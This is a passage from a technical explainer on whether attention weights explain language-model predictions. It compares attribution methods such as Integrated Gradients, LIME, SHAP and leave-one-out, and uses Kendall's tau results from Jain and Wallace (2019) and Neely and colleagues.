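# Disagreement among attribution methods and the case against attention as explanation

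## Attention weights, attribution scores and the argument at issue

Attribution methods aim to explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its contribution. For a language model, these parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits a text into before the model processes it. Developers use the scores to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence or on accidental patterns in its training data.

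Many language models also produce, without any extra procedure, numbers that look like such scores. At an attention step, the model averages over the positions in a text, and an attention weight is one position's share of that average, between 0 and 1. Researchers often colour a text by these weights and treat the result as a ranking of how much each token mattered, which makes the weights an attention-based explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this practice, partly because attention weights correlate only weakly with the scores of two attribution methods. Other researchers then compared attribution methods with one another and often found weak correlations too, so it is unclear what a weak correlation shows about attention.

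For a small experiment in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then ran several explanation methods on it. On a positive review, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to "wonderful" and "engaging". But attention rollout, which converts the model's attention weights into one score per token, tended to favour punctuation, stopwords and a marker token that the software adds at the start of every text.

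The mismatch alone does not show which method is wrong, or whether either is. The model may have gathered its evidence at the marker token, in which case rollout traces the route correctly but does not help identify the words that mattered. Or Integrated Gradients may have given high scores to words that a human reader expects but the model hardly used.

### Where attention weights come from

Most of the early debate concerned a simpler model than DistilBERT, a text classifier with a single attention step. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, present it as the typical model of the dispute. It first replaces each word with an embedding xᵢ, a list of numbers learned for that word. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, turns the embeddings into hidden states h₁, …, hₙ, one per position.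 A scoring function with learned parameters v and W then gives each hidden state a number, eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ), and a softmax converts these numbers into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The model adds up the hidden states in these proportions, c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, and a final layer computes the prediction from the single vector c. In tasks with two texts, such as question answering, eᵢ also depends on the question.

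The weight αᵢ belongs to the hidden state hᵢ, not to the word at position i, although heat maps display it on that word. The LSTM processes the whole sentence in both directions before the model computes the weights, so hᵢ can carry information from any word. Jain and Wallace suspected that this explained the weak correlations between attention weights and attribution scores, and they found much higher correlations in a variant without the LSTM. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar et al., 2020) reports that an ordinary LSTM classifier gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation marks on Yelp reviews. This is less strange than it looks if the hidden state at a comma carries information about the words around it.

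A transformer, the design behind DistilBERT and today's large language models, has no single attention weight per word because it computes attention in every layer and for every token, usually with several sets of weights in parallel. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices through the layers to get one score per input token.

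In detail, Abnar and Zuidema average the sets of weights within each layer into one matrix W. Each layer also adds its own input to its output, so they mix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which stands for a token passing straight through. With L layers this gives:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The scores are the marker token's row of the product. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) expands the product into a sum over routes. With two layers and three tokens, information from one input token can reach the final marker representation through any of three intermediate positions. Rollout multiplies the two weights along each route and adds the three results. Because rollout uses only attention weights, it does not account for what the rest of each layer does to the information.

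### The attribution methods

Attribution methods instead start from the model's output f(x) for one class, such as "positive", where x contains the embeddings of all n tokens.

The plain gradient score of token i is the length of the gradient of f with respect to that token's embedding, ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖. It measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed these scores for the sentence "I hate the movie", and "hate" stood out in all three of the recurrent models they tried.

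Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ. Bastings and Filippova call the plain gradient a measure of sensitivity and the product a measure of saliency. A model can be sensitive to changes at a position even when the current word there contributes little. Jain and Wallace's "gradient" score is the absolute value of this product. They differentiate with respect to the input entry that records which word is present, and by the chain rule that derivative equals ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists the score as input times gradient.

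Both scores describe the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the output has already levelled off there, the gradient can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated Gradients gets around this by averaging the gradient along a straight line that runs from a baseline x′ to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + a(x − x′)) da

The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information, such as a row of padding tokens. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

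DeepLIFT also runs the model on both the input and a baseline, and records how much each internal unit's activation changes between them. It then passes the difference in output back to the tokens layer by layer, using ratios of these changes instead of the derivatives a gradient method would use. A token can therefore receive a nonzero score even when its gradient is zero.

Leave-one-out needs no gradients at all. The score of token i is the change in the output when that token goes missing:

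f(x) − f(x without token i)

This takes n + 1 runs of the model. Jain and Wallace delete the word and record the size of the change. Others replace it with zeros or an unknown-word token.

LIME hides random subsets of the tokens, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the set of visible tokens. The fit gives more weight to samples closer to the full text, and each token's coefficient is its attribution score. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 samples per explanation.

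The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Suppose the tokens enter an empty text one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [v(tokens before i, plus i) − v(tokens before i)]

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are present, usually with baseline values in place of the others. An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the tokens. The average sentence in one of Jain and Wallace's film-review datasets has 19 tokens, which already means 2¹⁹, or 524,288, subsets. Practitioners therefore use approximations:

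- KernelSHAP fits a linear model to samples with hidden tokens, as LIME does, but with weights that would make the coefficients equal the Shapley values if it used every subset.
- Grad-SHAP averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.
- Deep-SHAP adapts DeepLIFT's ratios in a similar way, averaging over a set of baselines.

The usual grouping has gradient-based methods (gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT), perturbation-based methods (leave-one-out and LIME) and Shapley-style methods (the Shapley value and its approximations). These groups overlap. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME and that Grad-SHAP is as much a gradient method as a Shapley one. Leave-one-out is the term of the Shapley average in which token i is added last. Input times gradient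 is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. Some pairs of methods therefore share most of their arithmetic, which matters when somebody counts their agreement as evidence. Other pairs define "importance" differently, so their scores can differ without either method being in error.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement means the similarity of two methods' scores for the same prediction of the same model. Both Jain and Wallace and Neely and colleagues measure it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Take every pair of tokens. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same token of the two higher, and discordant if they put different ones higher. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

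τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here is "I hate the movie" again, with invented scores:

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| hate | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| movie | 0.40 | 0.3 |

Four tokens make six pairs. The columns order two of these pairs differently. Attention ranks "movie" above "hate" and "the" above "I", while the gradient reverses both. The other four pairs are concordant, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. This is low even though both methods rank "hate" and "movie" as their top two. If the methods differed on only one of the two pairs, tau would be 0.67 in either case, because it gives the order of two function words the same weight as the order of the two top-ranked words.

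Jain and Wallace open their paper with a negative film review in which "waste" has the highest attention weight. For this review, the tau between attention and gradient scores is 0.29. Ignoring ties, the two methods order roughly 65 of every 100 word pairs the same way. Two unrelated rankings have an expected tau of 0.

Neely and colleagues call the practice of judging an explanation method by how well it correlates with others "agreement as evaluation". Both defenders and critics of attention have relied on it. Abnar and Zuidema used Spearman's rank correlation to support rollout. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the last layer, the scores they got by blanking out each word in turn had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. On a DistilBERT model for film-review sentences, the same kind of model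 as in Kancharla's experiment, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. By this standard, rollout explains the first model well and the second poorly, unless the gradient scores are the poor explanation of the second.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Everyone in the dispute wants explanations to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

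The Integrated Gradients scores for the film review are plausible because they highlight "wonderful" and "engaging", the words a person would point to. Kancharla also rates the method highest for faithfulness, but the criterion was whether the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence the model's prediction", and the evidence was largely inspection of the plots. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out this kind of test because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Correlation with other methods seems to avoid this problem, since it involves no human judgement about which words ought to matter.

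### The argument and the counter-argument

Jain and Wallace do not set out their reasoning as a proof, but the part that concerns correlation comes to this:

1. If a method explains a model's predictions faithfully, its scores correlate with accepted measures of token importance, such as gradient and leave-one-out scores.
2. Attention weights correlate only weakly with those measures.
3. Therefore attention weights do not explain the model's predictions faithfully.

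The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Jain and Wallace state the first premise cautiously, as something "we might expect" of a faithful explanation. They deny that gradient and leave-one-out scores are ground truth, and they concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They also argue separately that very different attention weights often leave the prediction almost unchanged, and this argument does not depend on the correlation. Later authors have tended to repeat the conclusion without the cautions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), a study of the far larger Llama and Mistral models, still cites the 2019 paper for the claim that attention weights need not reflect a token's actual contribution.

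The counter-argument accepts the second premise and attacks the first. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, a workshop paper that preceded *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether any explanation method can serve as the standard for grading the others. Their answer was no, and the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If faithful methods must correlate with the accepted measures, this holds for the accepted measures as much as for attention.
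2. The accepted measures correlate only weakly with each other.
3. Therefore either some of the accepted measures are unfaithful themselves, or a faithful method need not correlate with them. In neither case does a weak correlation single out attention.

One accepted measure may be faithful and the rest not, in which case correlation with that measure would still be a good test. But identifying it requires some other test of faithfulness, which could be applied to attention directly. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, also found conflicting explanations outside text, for models trained on criminal-justice and credit data, with signs that the conflict grows with the complexity of the model. They call such conflicts, and the lack of a principled way to resolve them, the disagreement problem.

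The counter-argument removes a reason for rejecting attention as explanation but gives no reason to trust it. Neely and colleagues take no side on whether attention is explanation. Bastings and Filippova reject it on other grounds. They argue that if a developer wants to know which input words mattered, methods built for that purpose take in the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle. They find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradient scores instead of simply using those scores.

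The strength of the counter-argument depends on its second premise, an empirical claim that need not hold for every model. Neely and colleagues report the widespread weak correlations in DistilBERT. In the LSTM classifiers of the 2019 paper, however, gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

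## The 2019 test of attention against gradients and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace tested attention on twelve English datasets. Seven require a choice between two labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Four consist of questions about a passage. The last, SNLI, consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. On each dataset they trained the bidirectional LSTM classifier with one attention step. For comparison, they trained an averaging model, which has the same attention step but no LSTM, so each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position.

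### The procedure

For each text in the test set, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model and record the attention weights α₁, …, αₙ and the output ŷ, the probabilities of the possible labels.
2. Compute each word's gradient score, the absolute value of input times gradient, treating the attention weights as constants.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores.
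4. Delete one word, run the model again and record how far the output moved. Repeat this for every word to get the leave-one-out scores.
5. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores.

In step 4, "how far the output moved" means the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities:

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σ |ŷ_c − ŷ′_c|, summed over the labels c

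If deleting "waste" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability of "positive" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Both scores ignore the direction of a word's effect, so a word that counted against the prediction can rank as high as one that supported it. This makes the comparison fairer to attention, because attention weights cannot be negative.

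### What holding attention fixed leaves out

A word can affect the output by two routes. It changes the hidden states, and it changes the attention weights that the model computes from them. For the vector c = Σₜ αₜhₜ, from which the model makes its prediction, the product rule separates the two:

∂c/∂xᵢ = Σₜ αₜ ∂hₜ/∂xᵢ + Σₜ hₜ ∂αₜ/∂xᵢ

Jain and Wallace keep the left sum and drop the right one. In an appendix, they defend this as the natural choice for judging a heat map, because they want to know how the output responds to a small change in a word while the word's attention stays at the value the heat map shows.

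The gradient scores leave out a word's effect on the attention weights, so they can miss words that work mainly by redirecting attention. For example, if "not" affects a prediction mainly by making the model put more weight on the next word, its gradient score could be close to zero even though deleting it would change the prediction. Leave-one-out scores include this effect because the model recomputes its attention weights after every deletion. Attention correlated about as weakly with leave-one-out scores as with gradient scores, so the omitted effect cannot be the main reason for the weak correlations.

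### Results by task

The table gives the mean tau for each dataset, or the range of means across labels where Jain and Wallace report them separately. The last column gives the share of texts for which the correlation between the LSTM's attention and gradient scores was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Average tokens | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradient | Significant share |
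|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 | 58–59% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 | 99–100% |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 | 74–77% |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 | 31–48% |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 | 81–93% |
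| Diabetes (hospital records) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 | 100% |
| CNN (questions on news articles) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 99% |
| bAbI 1 (questions on artificial stories) | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 46% |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 57% |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 93% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 | 46–57% |

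On the film reviews, attention and gradient scores order nearly 70 of every 100 word pairs the same way. On 20 Newsgroups they agree on about 55, only slightly more than the 50 expected from unrelated rankings. The correlations are much higher in the averaging model, from 0.48 to 0.84.

The very low figure for 20 Newsgroups may partly reflect how little the classifier depends on its attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, retrained the LSTM classifiers with equal attention on every position. On 20 Newsgroups the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. If the weights matter so little to the model, there is little reason to expect their ranking to match anything. But this cannot fully explain the low figure, because the AG News classifier depends on its attention weights even less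 (F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960), and its tau was around 0.4.

The share of significant correlations says more about the length of the texts than about attention. For two unrelated rankings of n tokens, tau varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

At the 5% level, tau therefore has to exceed roughly 0.33 in a text of 19 tokens, but only 0.10 in one of 179 tokens and 0.03 in one of 2,188. This is why similar correlations on SST and IMDB are significant in about 60% of SST sentences but almost all IMDB reviews. Jain and Wallace make the same point in the caption to their results. A significant tau can still be weak, even though it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

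The same pattern holds in hospital notes, where a misleading explanation could do more harm. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the gradient comparison on five tasks, including predicting return to intensive care within 30 days and death within a year. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens. Mean tau in the LSTM ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and the correlation was significant in essentially every text. In the model without an LSTM, tau ranged from 0.55 to 0.89.

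In this replication, unlike on 20 Newsgroups, the attention step matters. Without it, the LSTM's AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was about ten percentage points lower. So the weak correlations also occur when attention improves the model's performance.

### The control

Jain and Wallace also correlated gradient scores with leave-one-out scores, because a low tau between attention and gradient scores would mean little if every pair of methods gave a low tau on these texts. On average, leave-one-out scores agreed better with gradients than with attention, by more than 0.2 tau. Gradients agreed better with leave-one-out scores than with attention, by about 0.25 tau. SNLI was the only exception.

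The paper prints these gaps, but the correlations themselves are on its companion website. Adding the gaps to the averages in the table above gives a tau of very roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between gradient and leave-one-out scores, which means the two measures order about 75 to 80 of every 100 word pairs the same way. This agreement is far from perfect, but clearly better than attention's agreement with either measure.

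Later accounts often leave out the test's control, which was the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that attention showed no consistent correlation with the two measures, but not that the measures correlated with each other. The summary in *Order in the Court*, by Neely and colleagues, also omits this. Wiegreffe and Pinter do note that the two measures "correlate well with each other".

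Omitting the control makes Jain and Wallace seem to hold attention to a standard that they never applied to the other methods. Their claim is comparative, because the control shows that in these models gradients and leave-one-out scores broadly agree with each other but not with attention. The objection that accepted measures would fail the same test is much weaker against that claim, at least for these two measures in LSTM classifiers.

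Even so, the control does not show that the two measures are right. Both estimate how much the output would change if a word were absent. Leave-one-out deletes the word, and input times gradient gives a linear estimate of the effect of shrinking its embedding to zero. The two should therefore agree to some extent, whether or not this change is the best definition of importance. Attention weights do not estimate this change, so their poor agreement with the two measures could mean that they measure importance badly or that they measure something else.

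### The objection about irrelevant words

Most words in a long review hardly affect the prediction, so their order in any ranking may be close to arbitrary. Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, so these words could lower the correlation even if attention and the gradient ranked the same few important words highest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this shortcoming of the metric and offer two replies.

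One reply relies on the control, which is the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores. If irrelevant words merely added noise, they should have lowered this correlation just as much, but they did not. This is good evidence against purely random noise, but attention could still agree with the other measures about the important words and differ from them on the rest. Gradient and leave-one-out scores estimate the same effect, so they can agree on the order of words even where the effects are tiny. Jain and Wallace accept that agreement may be strong for the top-k tokens alone, but they say it would be difficult to choose k and then to correlate two lists that may contain different words.

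Their other reply compares the LSTM with the averaging model, which is given the same texts, including the same irrelevant words. The averaging model's attention weights correlate more strongly with leave-one-out scores, with a tau about 0.375 higher. If noise from irrelevant words fully explained the LSTM's weak correlation, the averaging model should be affected too.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because in the averaging model part of the correlation is built in. There, hₜ depends on no word except the one at position t, so the sum Σₜ αₜ ∂hₜ/∂xᵢ shrinks to the single term αᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂xᵢ. The gradient score of a word is then its attention weight multiplied by another factor. Much the same is true of leave-one-out. When someone deletes word i, the remaining attention weights grow in proportion so that they again sum to 1, and c changes by

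αᵢ(c − hᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

Gradient and leave-one-out scores therefore both tend to rise with the attention weight, for irrelevant words as much as for important ones. It is unfair to expect the LSTM to match this model's tau of 0.7, because in the LSTM the gradient score of one word combines the attention weights of many positions.

The averaging model is better evidence for Jain and Wallace's diagnosis, that attention and gradient scores disagree because the LSTM spreads each word's information over many hidden states. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly by also computing gradient scores for the hidden states. In an LSTM trained on IMDB, attention had a tau of 0.36 with the gradient scores of the words and 0.77 with those of the hidden states. Some of that difference is again arithmetic, since each hidden state is multiplied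 by its attention weight when it enters c. But the difference also fits the view that attention weights are a fairly good guide to which hidden states the prediction depends on, and a much weaker guide to which words it depends on.

### What Jain and Wallace concede

Jain and Wallace prefer gradient and leave-one-out scores as a reference because each has a definite meaning in terms of the model's output, but they do not treat them as ground truth. They add that people can still find such scores hard to interpret in a nonlinear network. They set no threshold for how high tau should be, but claim that consistently poor correlation with more than one measure "ought to give pause to practitioners".

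The closest thing to a threshold in the paper is the correlation between the two reference measures, which I put at roughly 0.5 to 0.6. By that standard, attention in the LSTM falls short on every dataset, while attention in the averaging model mostly does not. But the benchmark comes from one pair of methods in one family of models, and Neely and colleagues later compared every method with every other and showed how much it can vary.

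The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title. Jain and Wallace tested only a few common forms of attention, focused on recurrent networks and left out tasks such as translation.

### How critics received the correlation test

In the best-known reply to the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments "convincing" and object instead to the paper's separate experiments with altered attention weights. They propose their own diagnostic as an additional way to judge attention, not as a correction to the correlations.

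*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), written independently at the same time, did not rerun the test either. Serrano and Smith call the test "a higher bar" than their own because it requires attention to account for the whole path from input words to output. They examined only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the final decision, and concluded that the weights are a noisy guide even to those. They compared attention with gradient-based rankings but declined to treat the gradients as a gold standard. In models with no encoder before the attention step, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, in line with the averaging model.

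Neither 2019 paper disputed that a good explanation should correlate with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Over the next two years, other researchers used this correlation to measure progress.

### Agreement becomes a yardstick

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* proposes a training procedure for LSTMs that penalises hidden states for pointing in similar directions, which encourages each one to carry different information. As part of the evidence that this makes attention more faithful, the paper reports that the correlation between attention and gradient scores rose by an average of 65% relative to an ordinary LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks, because they considered Kendall's tau misleading.

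Two datasets with very low starting points inflate that average, and the median rise is about 31%. The correlation fell on SNLI. Besides agreement, the paper reports erasure tests and human judgements.

Abnar and Zuidema relied more on agreement between methods. Besides attention rollout, they proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the marker token. In the last layer of their verb-number model, the rank correlation with gradient scores was 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. They concluded from such correlations that flow is more reliable than rollout. Raw attention does better by this measure in other layers. In the first layer, its correlation with the scores from blanking out words was 0.69, almost as high as rollout's in the last layer.

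Meister and colleagues used agreement to argue against sparse attention, a proposed improvement that replaces the softmax with a function that sets many weights to exactly zero. The hope was that this would leave a short list of influential words. In a small transformer trained on IMDB, sparse attention lowered the tau between attention and gradient scores from 0.67 to 0.44. Agreement generally declined, which they took as a sign that sparsity, if anything, makes attention less faithful. There were exceptions, such as the LSTM trained on SST, where tau rose from 0.25 to 0.45.

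Their reasoning shows that the standard for judging faithfulness was unsettled. In the same paragraph, they write that a lack of correlation does not disqualify attention, because importance measures are not ground truth, and they attribute this argument to Wiegreffe and Pinter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted the correlation test, and the caveat about ground truth came from Jain and Wallace. If that caveat holds, a fall in correlation is no better evidence of lost faithfulness than a low correlation is.

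All three papers compared attention with two reference scores, but none reports among its main results how well those two scores agreed with each other. The 2019 comparison was convincing in large part because it included that control.

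## What happens when every method is compared with every other

Neely and colleagues made the comparison that these three papers left out, testing whether newer attribution methods agree with one another any better than they agree with attention. In *Order in the Court* (2021) and again in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they measured Kendall's tau for every pair among six explanation methods: attention, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both papers draw on the same set of results. The six methods do not include input times gradient or leave-one-out, the reference measures in the 2019 test, so the experiment does not repeat Jain and Wallace's control.

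### The experiment

The experiment uses two models, Jain and Wallace's bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) and DistilBERT. The BiLSTM's attention-based explanation is its raw attention weights, while DistilBERT's is attention rollout for the marker token in the last layer.

In two of the five datasets, the model labels single texts as positive or negative. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews. Neely and colleagues kept about 78% of the IMDb reviews, dropping those longer than 240 tokens to save computing time. The other three datasets contain pairs of texts. They are SNLI, the similar MNLI, and Quora Question Pairs, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates.

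The researchers trained each model three times per dataset, from different random seeds, and explained its predictions on 500 randomly chosen test texts each time. For methods that need a baseline, they used padding tokens as the baseline.

### Attention is the outlier in one model only

On the BiLSTM, the five attribution methods had a mean tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. On DistilBERT, the means were 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention rollout. A tau of 0.43 means that two methods rank about 71 of every 100 token pairs in the same order. On DistilBERT, two attribution methods agree on only about 55 of every 100 pairs, and an attribution method and rollout agree on about 58.

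These means leave out two pairs, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because one method in each pair is a variant of the other. Averaging the published tables in the same way for each dataset gives the following:

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attribution methods with each other | BiLSTM: with attention | DistilBERT: attribution methods with each other | DistilBERT: with rollout |
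|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For the BiLSTM on film reviews, the attribution methods clearly agree less with attention than with each other. This is also true on MNLI and Quora, though the methods agree much less with each other there. On SNLI, they agree slightly more with attention than with each other. SNLI was also the one exception in Jain and Wallace's control, even though the two studies compute attention over sentence pairs differently.

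On DistilBERT, rollout agrees with the attribution methods at least as well as they agree with each other on all five datasets. The averages for individual pairs of methods, across the five datasets, show where the change between the models comes from:

| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.53 | 0.11 |
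| Attention and LIME | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Attention correlates about as weakly with the other methods on DistilBERT as it does on the BiLSTM, but it is no longer an outlier because the other methods also agree much less with one another. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same Shapley values, have a mean tau of only 0.09 on DistilBERT, down from 0.47 on the BiLSTM.

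The second premise of the counter-argument, that the accepted measures correlate only weakly with each other, is true for DistilBERT but false for the BiLSTM on film reviews. In the latter case, Jain and Wallace's comparative claim still holds with newer methods.

### How much the choice of pairs matters

The DistilBERT result depends on excluding the two pairs of closely related methods. On that model, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP have a mean tau of 0.48, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP have a mean tau of 0.52. Including these pairs raises the attribution methods' average agreement with each other from 0.11 to 0.19, slightly above rollout's 0.17.

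Neely and colleagues had good reason to exclude comparisons between variants of the same method, since these reveal little about whether different approaches agree. But the average still includes four comparisons between an Integrated Gradients method and a DeepLIFT method, which are close to being one comparison counted four times. Keeping only LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoids this and hardly changes the results. On DistilBERT, the three have a mean tau of 0.12 with each other and 0.17 with rollout, compared with 0.42 and 0.18 on the BiLSTM.

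Even the larger of the DistilBERT figures is small. On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have a mean tau of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.19. These sentences average 19 tokens in the 2019 data, and tau between two unrelated rankings of that length would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. For a single sentence, the agreement between these two methods is therefore often indistinguishable from chance. We can conclude that rollout is no worse than the other methods at agreeing with the rest, but not that it agrees with them well.

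### Attention weights the BiLSTM hardly needs

Neely and colleagues also report how accurate the models are with equal attention on every position, a check that Wiegreffe and Pinter had applied to the 2019 classifiers. The BiLSTM is almost as accurate without its learned attention weights. Its largest loss was on MNLI, where accuracy fell from 66.7% to 65.9%, and its average accuracy on IMDb rose slightly. DistilBERT lost 18 percentage points on MNLI and 10 on SNLI, but only one or two on the film reviews.

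Attention is therefore most clearly an outlier in models that classify about as well without it. This limits how far the BiLSTM result applies to attention in general, but it is not a reason to dismiss the result. Neely and colleagues point out that a model with equal attention weights may solve the task differently, so its similar accuracy does not prove that the original model ignored its weights.

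### A possible effect of the sign

On film reviews, attention also agrees less with gradient-based methods here than it did in Jain and Wallace's 2019 study. Its tau with Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM is 0.22 for IMDb and 0.11 for SST-2. The 2019 study used the same kind of model and found 0.37 and about 0.39 with input times gradient.

Part of the drop may come from the signs of the scores. Jain and Wallace took absolute values. LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the two SHAP variants give negative scores to tokens that count against the predicted label, and Neely and colleagues do not mention removing the sign. If their rankings kept it, the word "dull" in a review that the model labels positive could come last for all five methods, while attention, which has no negative weights, might place it near the top. Such words would lower attention's correlation with each of the other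 methods without reducing the agreement among those five. The contrast on film reviews, 0.66 against 0.13 or 0.22, may therefore overstate how much attention and the other methods differ on which words are influential.

### The missing rerun

Neither paper measures how well a method agrees with itself when run twice. This matters most for LIME, which draws random samples, so its scores vary somewhat between runs. If two runs of LIME had a tau of only 0.5 with each other, a tau of 0.17 between LIME and Integrated Gradients would look less bad than it does against the maximum of 1.

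Comparing Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP is a rough substitute for running the same method twice. When padding is the only baseline, both estimate the same average gradient, but Integrated Gradients uses regular steps between the baseline and the text, while Grad-SHAP uses random points. Their mean tau is 0.82 on the BiLSTM but only 0.48 on DistilBERT. Either the two calculations used different settings, or the approximation error on DistilBERT is large enough to change much of the ranking.

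Such errors would also tilt the comparison in rollout's favour. Random error in either of two scores lowers their correlation. Rollout involves no sampling and no approximate integral, so its comparison with a noisy method suffers from one source of error, whereas a comparison between two noisy methods suffers from two. In the classical theory of measurement error, the observed correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

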